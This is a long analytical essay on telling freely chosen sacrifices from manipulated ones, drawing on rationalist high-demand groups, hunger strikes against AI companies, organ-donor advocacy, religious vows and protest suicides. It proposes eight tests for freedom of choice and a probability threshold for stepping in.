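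How much this matters depends on what the newcomer does. Someone who gives $100 for malaria nets gets what she paid for, whatever the organisers think about AI. Someone who changes careers and moves to a new city to fight poverty has much more to lose. If she learns two years later that the people she admires think she is working on the wrong problem, she may change her mind partly to keep their respect.

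To avoid this, organisers could tell people at the first meeting which causes the movement's leaders consider most important, which ones they support themselves, and how members' priorities tend to change over time. A passing mention of AI at the end of a talk about poverty wouldn't be enough. Gleiberman complains that newer introductions do something similar, listing AI almost as an afterthought to climate change and pandemics. The best time to explain all this is before a weekend retreat, when newcomers don't yet have friends in the movement whom they could lose by leaving.

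Organisers should be equally open about how much they think people ought to give. Singer distinguishes what we should require of others from what we ought to do ourselves, so someone who accepts his argument might ask the public for 10% while believing everyone owes far more. Anyone deciding whether to take the pledge should know if the people asking for 10% think it is enough.

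## High-demand groups and protest fasts around AI risk

People who pledge to give 10% at least know when they have given enough, but those who think AI may soon kill everyone have no such limit. Some have joined small, closed groups that left them worse off, and others have fasted in public outside AI companies' offices.

### An insider's account

For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan (2025), a rationalist, spoke to ten people associated with the closed groups, including Brennan's own exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. People may tell a friend things they would hide from a reporter, but a friend may also find it harder to doubt them. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, thinks some of them did no real harm, and considers the wider community "remarkably functional".

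Brennan puts some of the blame on how the community attracts people. Yudkowsky's early essays, known as the Sequences, seem to promise an art of thinking that will solve readers' problems and admit them to a small elite shaping humanity's future. Newcomers then meet ordinary people with fairly ordinary advice. Some disappointed newcomers look for an authority who will perfect them and give them a part in saving the world. By Brennan's account, Yudkowsky has shown little interest in being that authority, but others have been willing.

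Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its members borrowed ideas from a roleplaying game, *Mage: the Ascension*, which they hoped would free them from social convention. Dill supposedly understood these ideas best, which gave him a lot of control. Interviewees allege sexual boundary violations and say that people were coerced into taking drugs. But one member had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He worked sixteen-hour days, ran a team of a dozen people and discovered that he was good at it.

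According to people who were there, no single person was to blame for the harm at Leverage Research, an independent research organisation. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might lie awake that night with panic attacks from a session she had undergone herself. The researchers wanted a complete theory of how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. In one exercise, people firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was only briefly annoyed with their partner might say they didn't love them, and then end the relationship. Researchers later came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many came to believe in the occult. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

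Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also expected a lot of its members, but it seems to have done them good. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. When he woke up tired, he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives to AI safety and global health charities. He also thinks nobody can live like that forever without burning out.

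Blume thought the stakes were just as high as people at Leverage did. But the work he put into the house taught him to program, which made it easier for him to earn a living anywhere, so he came to need the house less. People at Leverage could spend years becoming experts in a theory of the mind that no other employer wanted.

### Beliefs or isolation

Many academics who study abusive groups regard the groups' beliefs as secondary, and blame threats, lack of sleep, isolation or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed, saying that isolation had made things worse but that the beliefs were the main cause.

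Brennan finds this especially clear in the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists whom the authorities and the press have linked to six violent deaths. Its members spent years arguing for an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, in which a person should always escalate when threatened. One argument for the policy is that nobody gains by threatening someone who always fights back. But it is terrible advice if the other side hasn't heard of the policy or, like a police officer making an arrest, can't back down.

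Brennan's best evidence is the case of Maximilian Snyder, who allegedly murdered Curtis Lind, a landlord and the main witness against several members of the group. Before his arrest, Snyder seems to have had little contact with the group's alleged leader, Jack "Ziz" LaSota, beyond reading her blog. If he did kill Lind, it probably wasn't because LaSota had isolated him or deprived him of sleep. But most of the blog's readers have presumably never hurt anyone, so the beliefs can't fully explain the killing either.

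Outsiders would notice the Zizians' beliefs more than anything else because the group published its ideas, while what happened among its members was private. Brennan admits that any account of their internal life is speculative, because the group has no former members and people who join tend to drop their old friends. Several interviewees said the main sign that someone had joined was that they vanished from the internet for months.

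In Black Lotus, the beliefs themselves isolated people. Dill taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. If an outsider was popular, Dill pointed out or made up ways that person exploited the weak. A member who believed this had no reason to ask an outsider for a second opinion. One interviewee considered this outlook the group's worst harm and took a long time to trust people again.

Dill also controlled which opinions a dissenter heard. If a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others to talk to the follower about it. If three told Dill he was wrong, he would send the fourth. If he asks four followers, and each independently has a one in four chance of siding with him, there is a 68% chance that at least one will. The dissenter then hears from a friend who thinks Dill was right, and never learns about the others. This is manipulation on Breakey's account,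 even if the friend is honest, because Dill has left out the evidence against himself.

Leverage isolated its researchers without anyone planning it. The organisation provided their housing, meals, transport and most of their friends, and even handled their mail. Its research groups kept their work secret from each other, so the saner groups couldn't restrain the rest. Other rationalists' disapproval added to the isolation, because researchers who had to defend Leverage at every party stopped going to parties. Brennan therefore advises staying friends with people in troubled groups and talking to them about ordinary things.

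The interviewees are probably right that ideas did real damage, and scholars who treat beliefs as mere excuses would miss that. But bad ideas do much less damage to people who regularly spend time with others who think those ideas are silly.

### Saving the world by repairing oneself

Several interviewees thought consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong, was one of the riskier ideas to act on. Dill convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. It seemed to follow that they should spend any amount of time, money and emotional energy on helping him recover. Nobody could check his promise until then, and if he was still depressed after a year of their help, they could conclude that he needed more of it. Clara faced a similar argument from an organiser whose number of people to save kept growing.

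The danger from AI can have a similar effect on people who have no Dill in their lives. Someone who expects human extinction may see little point in being a nurse or a novelist, but few people have the skills to work on AI safety. Brennan describes people who drift between small grants and badly run nonprofits, and unlucky ones who end up in a dysfunctional group. People who think their own procrastination or trauma is keeping them from preventing extinction will try almost anything to fix it.

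Many of these groups tried very long conversations about their members' own minds. When Brennan asked what daily life had been like, someone from a troubled group remembered tense ten-hour discussions of whether eating the last chip meant that a person intended to let their comrades down. People from groups that worked well remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job, and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Within Leverage, teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to do better than those that spent their days examining each other.

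This pattern comes from a small number of interviews, and people who were already unhappy may have been more drawn to talking about their minds. But the conversations could plausibly do harm themselves, because nobody can prove that they have got rid of their selfishness, so whoever leads the session can always ask for more. A programmer, by contrast, can show that a program runs. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on clear thinking, avoided the worst of this. It mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

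Many members also had nowhere else to go. They were ill, out of work or barely able to pay rent in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some were transgender people whose families had cut them off. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that two people can have opposite experiences of the same organisation, and that a major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. Blume was as vulnerable as most when he arrived, and his group could have treated him badly with little risk of losing him. It happened not to, so his vulnerability didn't determine how things turned out.

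Some members may have valued the sacrifice for its own sake. Brennan writes that even guilt and martyrdom could be appealing, because they let people see themselves as willing to give up everything for a belief. This resembles Kruglanski's idea that people make sacrifices in order to matter. A group can exploit that wish if its members can feel important only by staying in the group.

### Are such groups commoner here?

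One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about. Abuse, bad workplaces and even murder occur everywhere, but few murders involve a theory of rational choice. Magazines rarely write about a manager who bullies staff at an ordinary company, and if one did, nobody would describe the article as a study of the manager's whole profession.

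Brennan considers this possibility but can't rule it out. Half a dozen groups might be a lot or a few, depending on how many small, intense groups rationalists have formed and how often similar groups go wrong elsewhere. A fair comparison would pick a hundred shared houses and start-ups founded by rationalists and a hundred founded by, say, yoga teachers, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Nobody seems to have done this. Even without that comparison, we can learn from the interviews how things went wrong at Leverage.

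### What the courts have to decide

The Zizians are now mainly a matter for the criminal courts. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026) lists the six deaths. A member died during an attack on a Californian landlord, and someone later killed the landlord. A couple, Rita and Richard Zajko, were shot in their home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve 2022. A second member and a border patrol agent, David Maland, died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025.

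In June 2026 prosecutors charged the couple's daughter, Michelle Zajko, with their murder and said she had not acted alone. She denies any involvement. She is also accused of providing the gun that killed Maland. Zajko, LaSota and Daniel Blank face charges in Maryland of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. LaSota also faces a federal gun charge, and by late June a judge had agreed to her lawyers' request for a competency evaluation. Her lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

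Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder in Vermont and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers question the accuracy of the police accounts of the shootout (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026) and say they have received little of the evidence after 18 months (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). A hearing in late September was the first in more than a year (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

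These cases may establish who shot whom, but they are unlikely to show how freely anyone joined the group or gave up friends and family for it. Courts would have to examine that only if a defendant argued that someone else controlled her, and she would then have a strong personal interest in the answer. Killing another person is also not self-sacrifice, even if the killer has given up a great deal. The public record so far supports almost no conclusion about how freely the members acted, and one of the accused disputes the label "cult".

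### The fasts of 2025

The protest fasts are easier to judge because the people who fasted said publicly what they were doing and why. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. In a statement posted as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he said that "we are in an emergency" and that the race to build more powerful AI threatened life on Earth. He ended the fast after 30 days.

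Reichstadter, then 45, had owned a jewellery business in Florida. In *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, Zhou (2025) reports him saying that he put a 20-year career on hold in 2022 to warn people about AI. He also protested for abortion rights that year, and he later co-founded the protest group Stop AI. He was therefore willing to take part in demanding protests before Stop AI existed, and as a co-founder he is unlikely to have been manipulated by its recruiters. This doesn't rule out private pressure, but the public evidence suggests that he chose freely.

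When he ended his fast, he wrote that people with everything at stake "cannot stand by", according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). He could have meant, as Luther did, that he could not live with himself if he acted otherwise. If he fasted because it seemed right to him, his fast was voluntary on Colburn's account.

Reichstadter's example inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to fast outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi's statement, in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, repeats some of Reichstadter's sentences almost word for word. One person's sacrifice clearly led to another's here, as the selection argument predicts. But people who sign a petition also use someone else's words, and Trazzi had presumably thought about the danger long before he saw anyone fast, since he had worked in the field.

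Neither company responded to the protests, according to UnHerd. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, which introduces a documentary, Trazzi defends his fast by citing press coverage and support from DeepMind employees. The press did cover the fast, but he is judging his own protest, and employees can sympathise with a protester without changing what their company builds. If the fast achieved nothing, it may have been unwise, but that wouldn't make his choice to fast less free.

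### Elliot Callender's conditions

Elliot Callender, who is 22, began fasting outside Anthropic's headquarters in late November 2026. The protest is against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves itself and each improved version gets better at making further improvements. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast:

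1. Anthropic puts a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone".
2. Anthropic stops all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI development.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI in the United States.
5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition.
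6. Someone comes up with a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health falls below limits he has set for himself.

The first four depend on other people, and he is unlikely to get most of them. The fifth and eighth matter more for whether he is free to stop. He can end the fast if he finds something better to do, without admitting defeat or betraying the cause, and he has said in advance that he won't sacrifice his health without limit. Someone whom a group had pushed to fast to the death would probably not publish these terms.

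The conditions are not a guarantee, however. A long fast can cause lasting harm or death, and it may affect the judgment he needs to decide when to stop. Health limits protect him better if he has agreed to have them applied by someone who doesn't care whether the protest succeeds. He also posts daily updates, and a sign beside him shows how many days he has fasted. As the fast gets longer, it becomes more newsworthy and may become more embarrassing to give up.

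Callender's beliefs don't depend on a closed group. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) notes that Anthropic said in a November financial filing that its technology had passed a threshold calling for precautions against RSI. The company's prospectus also warned investors that AI could end humanity. Callender can therefore check at least part of his case against statements by the company he is protesting, though they don't settle whether a fast is a good response to the danger.

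Callender is open about wanting to put pressure on Anthropic. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes his remark that a very long fast would be "bad press for Anthropic". This is a little like Mark threatening to hurt himself if his wife, Carola, didn't eat the lunch he had cooked. But Carola had to deal with Mark alone, whereas Anthropic has a large staff and the public can judge whether the demands are reasonable. In any case, the pressure matters to how free Anthropic's response would be, but it isn't evidence of how freely Callender is fasting.

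Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender was on the tenth day of his fast on 2 December.

### Encouragement and restraint

The organisations that oppose advanced AI disagree about aims and tactics. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, Reichstadter says Stop AI holds that superintelligence is too dangerous ever to build, while Pause AI would allow it once people can build it safely. Both of Stop AI's founders had belonged to Pause AI. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), an organiser named Elmore says "I kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which Pause AI rejects.

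The ban on lawbreaking restrains people who might otherwise risk prison. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail in 2026 after locking OpenAI's doors, and describes her as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. But a fast on a public pavement needn't break any law, so the ban doesn't discourage it. A group that wanted to protect its members' health would need a separate rule.

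Reichstadter sees personal sacrifice as a way to change public opinion. He cites the 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, where thousands of schoolchildren went to jail, and says their arrests led directly to the introduction of the Civil Rights Act. The example supports his view that sacrifice can work, but it is less clear that the children chose freely, since a child may find it harder than an adult to refuse when classmates are marching.

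The interviewer also asked why Yudkowsky wasn't on hunger strike. Reichstadter replied that people can find many reasons not to do things. This might be a fair comment about one famous man, but a 20-year-old listener with the same fears could hear it as an accusation. Thinking that a fast won't help is a legitimate reason not to join one, even for someone who believes that AI may kill everyone.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* reported the post to the moderators. The reader thought the fast would get attention mainly from people who already agreed, and that publicity would encourage others to harm themselves for the same attention. Another replied that effective altruists are too quick to assume that hunger strikes don't work. Critics in the movement have also argued for a strong presumption that anyone who decides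 to risk their life for the cause has miscalculated, particularly if others who share their values disagree with them about what it will achieve.

The worry about imitation has some support, since Trazzi followed Reichstadter, and a second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. The first reader also suggested that a hidden purpose of such fasts is to show loyalty to other radicals. That suggestion has much less support, because it is a guess about a stranger's motives, and people could make the same guess about anyone who gives something up in public.

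On Thanksgiving several people sat with Callender around a table of empty plates. Such company can comfort him, but it can also make the fast harder to stop, since he would be letting down the people who came. But if they have told him they would be just as glad to see him eat, he can stop without losing their respect.

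## Tests for telling free sacrifice from manipulated sacrifice

A doctor looking after a hunger striker in prison has a duty to ask the striker every day, in private, whether they still want to fast, but nobody has that duty toward Callender. Hospitals that accept kidneys from living donors and religious orders that accept lifelong vows also have to decide whether someone is choosing freely, and they have written procedures for doing so.

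### The doctor's private question

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991) holds that a decision has no moral force if threats, peer pressure or coercion produced it. *Force-Feeding and Coercion* (Reyes, 2007) says the association updated the text in 2006 partly because hunger strikes were changing. Under the current version, from 2017, the doctor first checks that the prisoner is mentally able to decide, then explains what a long fast does to the body and asks the prisoner to explain it back.

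The doctor and the prisoner on hunger strike have to talk out of earshot of everyone else, including other prisoners, and any interpreter must have no connection to the prison. Every day the doctor asks whether the prisoner wants to continue, and what should happen once the prisoner can no longer communicate. The doctor also finds out whether the prisoner would fast to death if nobody met the prisoner's demands.

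Privacy matters because anyone around a prisoner may put pressure on him. His cellmates may expect him to keep fasting while his mother begs him to stop and the guards threaten him with isolation. The declaration forbids doctors to add to the pressure, for example by treating him only if he eats. If he refuses feeding in advance, freely and with full information, the doctor should normally respect that even after he can no longer speak for himself. If the doctor thinks the prisoner wrote the refusal under duress, the doctor may, in rare cases, revive him and ask again. If he still wants to fast, the doctor should accept that.

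The declaration is a statement of ethics and gives no figures on how often these interviews uncover pressure. That would be hard to measure, because a prisoner who tells the doctor he wants to stop may have escaped his cellmates' influence for a moment, or he may be giving in to the guards.

### Someone on the donor's side

Since 2007, American transplant centres have had to provide an independent advocate for every prospective living organ donor. The idea dates from the first living donation, when the surgeon Joseph Murray gave the donor a separate medical team. It became official policy after a liver donor died in 2002.

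*The Independent Living Donor Advocate*, by Hays, LaPointe Rudow and colleagues, describes an advocate who takes no regular part in treating organ recipients, whose doctors naturally want the transplant to happen. The advocate asks donors why they want to give, has them describe the risks in their own words, and looks for pressure from relatives. The advocate may suggest a cooling-off period if a donor hesitates, and helps donors who back out decide what to tell the patient. Hays and colleagues also want advocates to be able to veto donors who are unwilling, badly informed or at high risk of coercion, though others would leave the decision to the whole team.

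In 2015 Hays and colleagues had no data on whether advocates made any difference, and they suggested studying whether advocates affect donors' later regret. Surveys of donors offer some indirect reassurance. In *Health status of living kidney donors and attitude toward donation*, a German study, 92% of 1,231 donors said donating had been their own idea. About 46% thought the preparation had taken too long, and only three people thought it had been too short. But the survey covered only people who had donated. According to the review *Psychological Impact of Living Kidney Donation*, some donors prepare their answers or withhold information so that the hospital will accept them. A donor under pressure from a group could do the same.

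Hospitals may also suspect donors just because a community recruited them. *Do Community-Solicited NDDs Experience More Coercion to Donate a Kidney* (Serur, Bretzlaff et al., 2015) compared such donors with others who had given a kidney to a stranger. The two groups gave identical answers on a coercion questionnaire. That is mildly reassuring, but the questionnaire may miss subtle pressure.

WWRN's *True Charity Begins On Operating Table* describes a much harder case, which a Toronto hospital had to decide. Ashwyn Falkingham, a young Australian, belonged to the Jesus Christians, a group of about 30 people who hand over their savings and live communally. More than half, including their leader, David McKay, had given a kidney. Falkingham offered one of his to a Canadian woman he had met through a website. A psychologist, a social worker and a bioethicist questioned him about his motives, the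 risks and any coercion, and the hospital set a date for the surgery. His mother then wrote that he hadn't been able to make an independent decision since he joined. She said he wouldn't come to a family Christmas without another member, or discuss the donation unless McKay was there.

The hospital cancelled the operation, officially because Falkingham wanted publicity, although it had known all along that a television crew was following him. People can freely do things for publicity, so that reason didn't address his mother's question about whether he was able to refuse.

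McKay accepted that the group had "enormous influence" over Falkingham but denied that it was improper. Bitter Winter reports that the journalist Jon Ronson, who spent a year studying the group, later withdrew a claim that McKay had instructed members to donate. According to WWRN's *Blood sacrifice*, McKay told members about his own plan and invited anyone else who was interested to let him know, and most did. That isn't an order, but people who have given up their families and savings to follow a leader may find it hard to decline his invitation. The hospital could have asked Falkingham to spend a month away from the group and then interviewed him again.

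### Trying the life first

To test whether a commitment is free, religious orders rely more on time than on interviews. The Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* makes a vow void if the person took it out of grave and unjust fear or because of deceit ("malice" in the English translation), but most other legal acts done out of such fear remain valid unless a judge sets them aside.

The Vatican doesn't let anyone become a novice before seventeen or take perpetual vows before twenty-one. Novices can leave at any time during the first year or two, and members under temporary vows can leave when those vows expire. Before their first vows, members hand over the management of their possessions to anyone they like. Even if the order requires them to give up everything, they keep ownership until the day of their perpetual vows. If Martin's movement had followed these rules, he would have kept his $40,000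 for at least four years. Superiors may not press members to reveal what is on their conscience, whereas in Lifton's account of thought reform, confession was one of the main tools.

The system has weaknesses too. Novices learn what the life is like by living it, but they may hear very little from people who think it is a mistake. They must spend twelve months inside the community, and they can't take up outside studies that don't serve their training. The order itself largely judges whether they came freely, and it may badly need recruits. The code provides no evidence about how well this works. It would help to know how many novices leave or are not admitted to vows, because if almost none did, the trial period would look like a formality.

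### Eight tests

These procedures and the earlier cases suggest eight things to check. Each check can wrongly flag a free sacrifice as manipulated or miss a manipulated one.

Accurate information matters because nobody can agree to a loss they don't know about. But a mother can freely give her daughter a kidney even if she hardly listens to the risks because no likely figure would change her mind. Someone can also have all the facts and not be free, like a movement member who knows exactly what her inheritance is worth and hands it over to avoid losing her home.

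On Olsaretti's account, a member's sacrifice is forced if the member makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. A test that looked only at people's alternatives would wrongly count Daisy's neighbour in the desert city as forced to stay, since the neighbour has no acceptable alternative but stays out of love for the place. It would also miss the manipulation of a donor who relied on forged accounts, because he could have kept his money and lived comfortably.

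One test is whether a person can leave without losing much. Someone who can is able to correct a mistake, and leaders have more reason to treat them well. The sociologist Michael Biggs (2005) mentions two Sikh leaders in India, Master Tara Singh and Sant Fateh Singh, who each promised in the early 1960s to fast to death and then abandoned the fast. Tara Singh took the blame and lost his standing, so anyone who later made such a promise knew they might lose theirs by stopping. Still, a monk who would miss his brothers after thirty years may be staying freely, and a fraudulent investment club can manipulate its members yet be very easy to leave once it has their money.

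Time and privacy allow fear, guilt and excitement to wear off. But a quick decision isn't necessarily forced. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade has no time or privacy, and 88% of the German kidney donors decided in less than three months. Pressure can still affect a decision made slowly, as it may have for Martin, who took two years to agree to give away everything while the organisers kept his weekends full throughout.

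Contact with critics gives people a chance to hear what the group leaves out. An enclosed nun has little such contact, but she may have heard every objection from her family before she entered. By contrast, a pupil who has learned to see doubt as selfish can talk to critics every day without taking in anything they say.

Breakey's sunlight test is whether an influence would still work if the person influenced knew about it. Suppose the friend who took Ines to her first meeting was hoping to go out with her. She might have stayed at home if she had known, so the friend's influence might fail the test, but her gift was still free because she later read the accounts and judged them for herself. Open threats, though coercive, pass the test. The threat against the women in NXIVM worked because they knew that the leaders held their photographs.

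If a group turns down excessive offers, that is some evidence that it cares about its members, because it gives up something it could have used. The Jesus Christians seem to have shown no such restraint. Karim says in *Kidneys for Jesus* that six of them approached the Mayo Clinic together in 2003, and Cultic Studies Review (2005) quotes McKay calling the euphoria after the operation "contagious". But a donor whom nobody restrains may be acting freely, as Kravinsky probably was when he gave a kidney to a stranger. A group may also refuse some volunteers only because others would serve its purposes better.

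Whether people still approve of their sacrifice after leaving the group is useful evidence, because the group no longer controls what they hear or stand to lose. But former members may have someone new to please. In *Self-Immolation in Context, 1963-2012*, Biggs describes how China used a 2001 protest in Tiananmen Square, where several followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong tried to kill themselves, for propaganda. At a press conference the next year, one survivor called the movement an "evil cult". Another said he still believed in it, and Biggs can't tell whether he was sincere or was helping to make the propaganda more credible. Both statements are weak evidence because the state had power over both survivors. People may also approve of a sacrifice they were manipulated into because they don't want to admit that they lost a great deal for nothing.

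### Quang Duc's death in Saigon

Thich Quang Duc, the elderly monk who died in protest in 1963, knew that he would die and why he was doing it. The committee behind the protest had turned down younger monks as too impulsive.

He also had a long time to think about such a death. Biggs traces the practice to Chinese Buddhist texts from the fourth century onwards, and says there were similar deaths in French Indochina in the 1920s and 1930s, after Quang Duc had entered monastic life. So the committee didn't have to give him the idea during a crisis. Nothing suggests that his training had left him unable to question the tradition of honouring such deaths. A critic could object that this tradition had been shaping his values for decades, but outside influences shape everyone's values.

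The committee's refusals of younger monks are evidence of restraint, but they also made the protest more effective. The organisers invited American journalists to watch, and the assembled monks chanted slogans in English for them. A calm elder would impress that audience more than an impulsive young man. We can't tell how much the committee was motivated by protecting the younger monks and how much by impressing the audience.

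Biggs notes a claim that the president, Ngo Dinh Diem, received a warning three days before Quang Duc's death and didn't take it seriously. The committee had received Quang Duc's offer only two days before he died, so if the claim is true, the organisers had decided before he came forward that somebody would die. We also don't know whether anyone without a stake in the protest spoke to him alone, or whether he could have withdrawn without disgrace once the journalists were on their way.

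Biggs argues in *Dying for a Cause—Alone?* that protests of this kind undermine the common explanation that organisations indoctrinate people into suicide attacks. His argument is a reason not to assume that the committee must have indoctrinated Quang Duc, but it applies less strongly to him than to people who acted alone, because the committee arranged his death.

He probably chose freely. His age, lucidity and long familiarity with the practice suggest this, and there is no sign of threats or lies. Even so, a hospital would be in serious trouble if it accepted a kidney after two days on the word of people who wanted the operation to happen.

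Other people soon followed his example. The yearly rate of suicide protests in the newspaper records Biggs searched was seventeen times as high from 1963 to 1970 as from 1919 to 1962. Outside South Vietnam, it was eight times as high. Editors may have been more willing to report such deaths after 1963, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

This imitation doesn't make Quang Duc's choice less free. Biggs finds no one who died this way hoping that others would do the same. But the committee could screen only the volunteers who came to it, not the people who saw the news photograph. The largest recorded wave of such protests was in India in 1990, over university places for lower castes. Rajeev Goswami, the student whose act started it, survived and later said he had acted on a momentary impulse. Biggs is inclined to believe him, because a survivor would have more reason to claim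 heroic resolve.

Biggs concludes that a suicide protest becomes a model for others when people approve of it. Hundreds or thousands of mourners attended the funerals of some Tibetans who died this way. A movement that honours one such death therefore puts pressure on people it will never meet, some of whom may be young, in despair or acting on impulse.

### Four cases side by side

The table applies the eight tests to Quang Duc, the adults who died at Jonestown, the staff of Leverage Research and people who pledge 10% of their income.

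| Test | Quang Duc | Jonestown | Leverage Research | 10% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | Yes, about his own death | No | Unknown | Mostly |
| Acceptable alternative | Probably | No, for most | Varied | Yes |
| Affordable exit | Unknown | No | Often not | Yes, for most |
| Time and privacy | Two days; privacy unknown | No | Time, but little privacy | Yes |
| Contact with critics | Unknown | Almost none | Limited | Yes |
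| Influence that survives disclosure | Unknown | No | Unknown | Mostly |
| Group restrains offers | Yes, for mixed reasons | No | Unknown | Yes, by asking for 10% |
| Approval after leaving | Impossible to know | Impossible to know for the dead | Unknown for most | Unknown |

One private conversation between Quang Duc and an outsider might have settled most of the unknowns about him. Researchers could fill in the last entry for the pledge only by finding people who had stopped giving, and those people are easy to lose track of.

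### Why one test isn't enough

We should not judge whether a sacrifice is free by counting how many tests it passes. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade has no time, no privacy and no critic to consult, yet his act may be completely free. A donor who relies on forged accounts could pass all but two of the tests, but the donation would still be manipulated because it depends on a lie.

Whether a person knew the truth and had an acceptable alternative bears directly on whether their choice was free. Most of the other tests help us find out whether anyone hid the truth from them or pressured them. The nun's lack of contact with critics, for example, is a reason to ask what she knew before she entered. If she was well informed, the worry largely disappears.

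When manipulation is rare, even a fairly accurate test will often give false warnings. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 volunteers are under serious pressure, and an interview identifies 80% of them but also raises a false alarm about 10% of the other 950. It flags 40 people who are under pressure and 95 who aren't, so only about 30% of its warnings are correct. If those 135 people take a second test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, it would flag 32 who are under pressure and about 10 who aren't, so about 77% of its warnings would be correct. But it would also clear eight people who were under pressure. In practice the mistakes are related, because a volunteer who has rehearsed for one interviewer can fool another. A warning should therefore normally lead to more questions, preferably of a different kind, such as what happened to the last member who refused.

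Some signs are ambiguous even after more questions. *Predictors of decision ambivalence and the differences between actual living liver donors* points out that a donor's mixed feelings may come from coercion or careful thought, and that a donor with no doubts may not have understood the risks. It suggests that staff step in when a donor scores 4 or more on its ambivalence scale. People who went on to donate scored 3.8 on average, so this rule would probably flag a large share of them.

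### More to lose, more to check

Freedom comes in degrees because a person can know most of the facts, have a tolerable but unattractive alternative, or feel pressure that is hard but not impossible to resist. *Analysis of Donor Motivations in Living Donor Liver Transplantation* reports the argument that a donor completely free of obligation is unrealistic, since the patient may die without the transplant. A daughter who gives part of her liver to her father will feel some pressure however carefully the hospital treats her, so the hospital has to decide how much pressure is too much.

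How likely manipulation must be before we step in should depend on what the person stands to lose. Let p be the chance that a sacrifice is manipulated, L the harm of letting a manipulated one go ahead, and B the harm of blocking a free one. Blocking does less harm on average than allowing the sacrifice if p × L > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently if p > B ÷ (B + L). If the two harms are equal, we should step in only when manipulation is more likely than not. If L is nine times B, any chance above 10% is enough. L is greater when the loss is larger or permanent, so a lower chance of manipulation then justifies stepping in.

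The obvious objection is that B can grow too. When the hospital rejected Falkingham, he lost the chance to do something he cared about, and the woman in Toronto needed dialysis. This is a good reason not to ban large sacrifices, but a weaker reason not to delay them, since waiting usually does much less harm than a refusal. Delay can still be hard on donors, however. *Twenty Years of Unspecified Kidney Donation* describes a donor who had passed every test, then waited months for an operation and felt that the hospital was stalling while so many people needed kidneys. In an emergency, such as when someone is drowning, there is no time for any checks.

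Someone who can drop a 10% pledge next year probably needs only honest information and a few days to think. Before accepting Martin's $40,000, the organisers should have shown him the accounts and encouraged him to take outside advice over several weeks. Someone considering a lifelong vow should try out the life for years first, and a kidney donor should talk in private to someone with no stake in whether the operation goes ahead.

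No group that hopes to benefit from a member's death can properly check whether the member is offering to die freely. The World Medical Association allows doctors to respect a prisoner's decision to fast to death, but it expects them to have asked the prisoner about it privately every day, without letting anyone else's interests affect their judgment. Organisers who have already invited journalists can't be that impartial, so they should refuse every such offer, even one that may be free, as Quang Duc's may have been.
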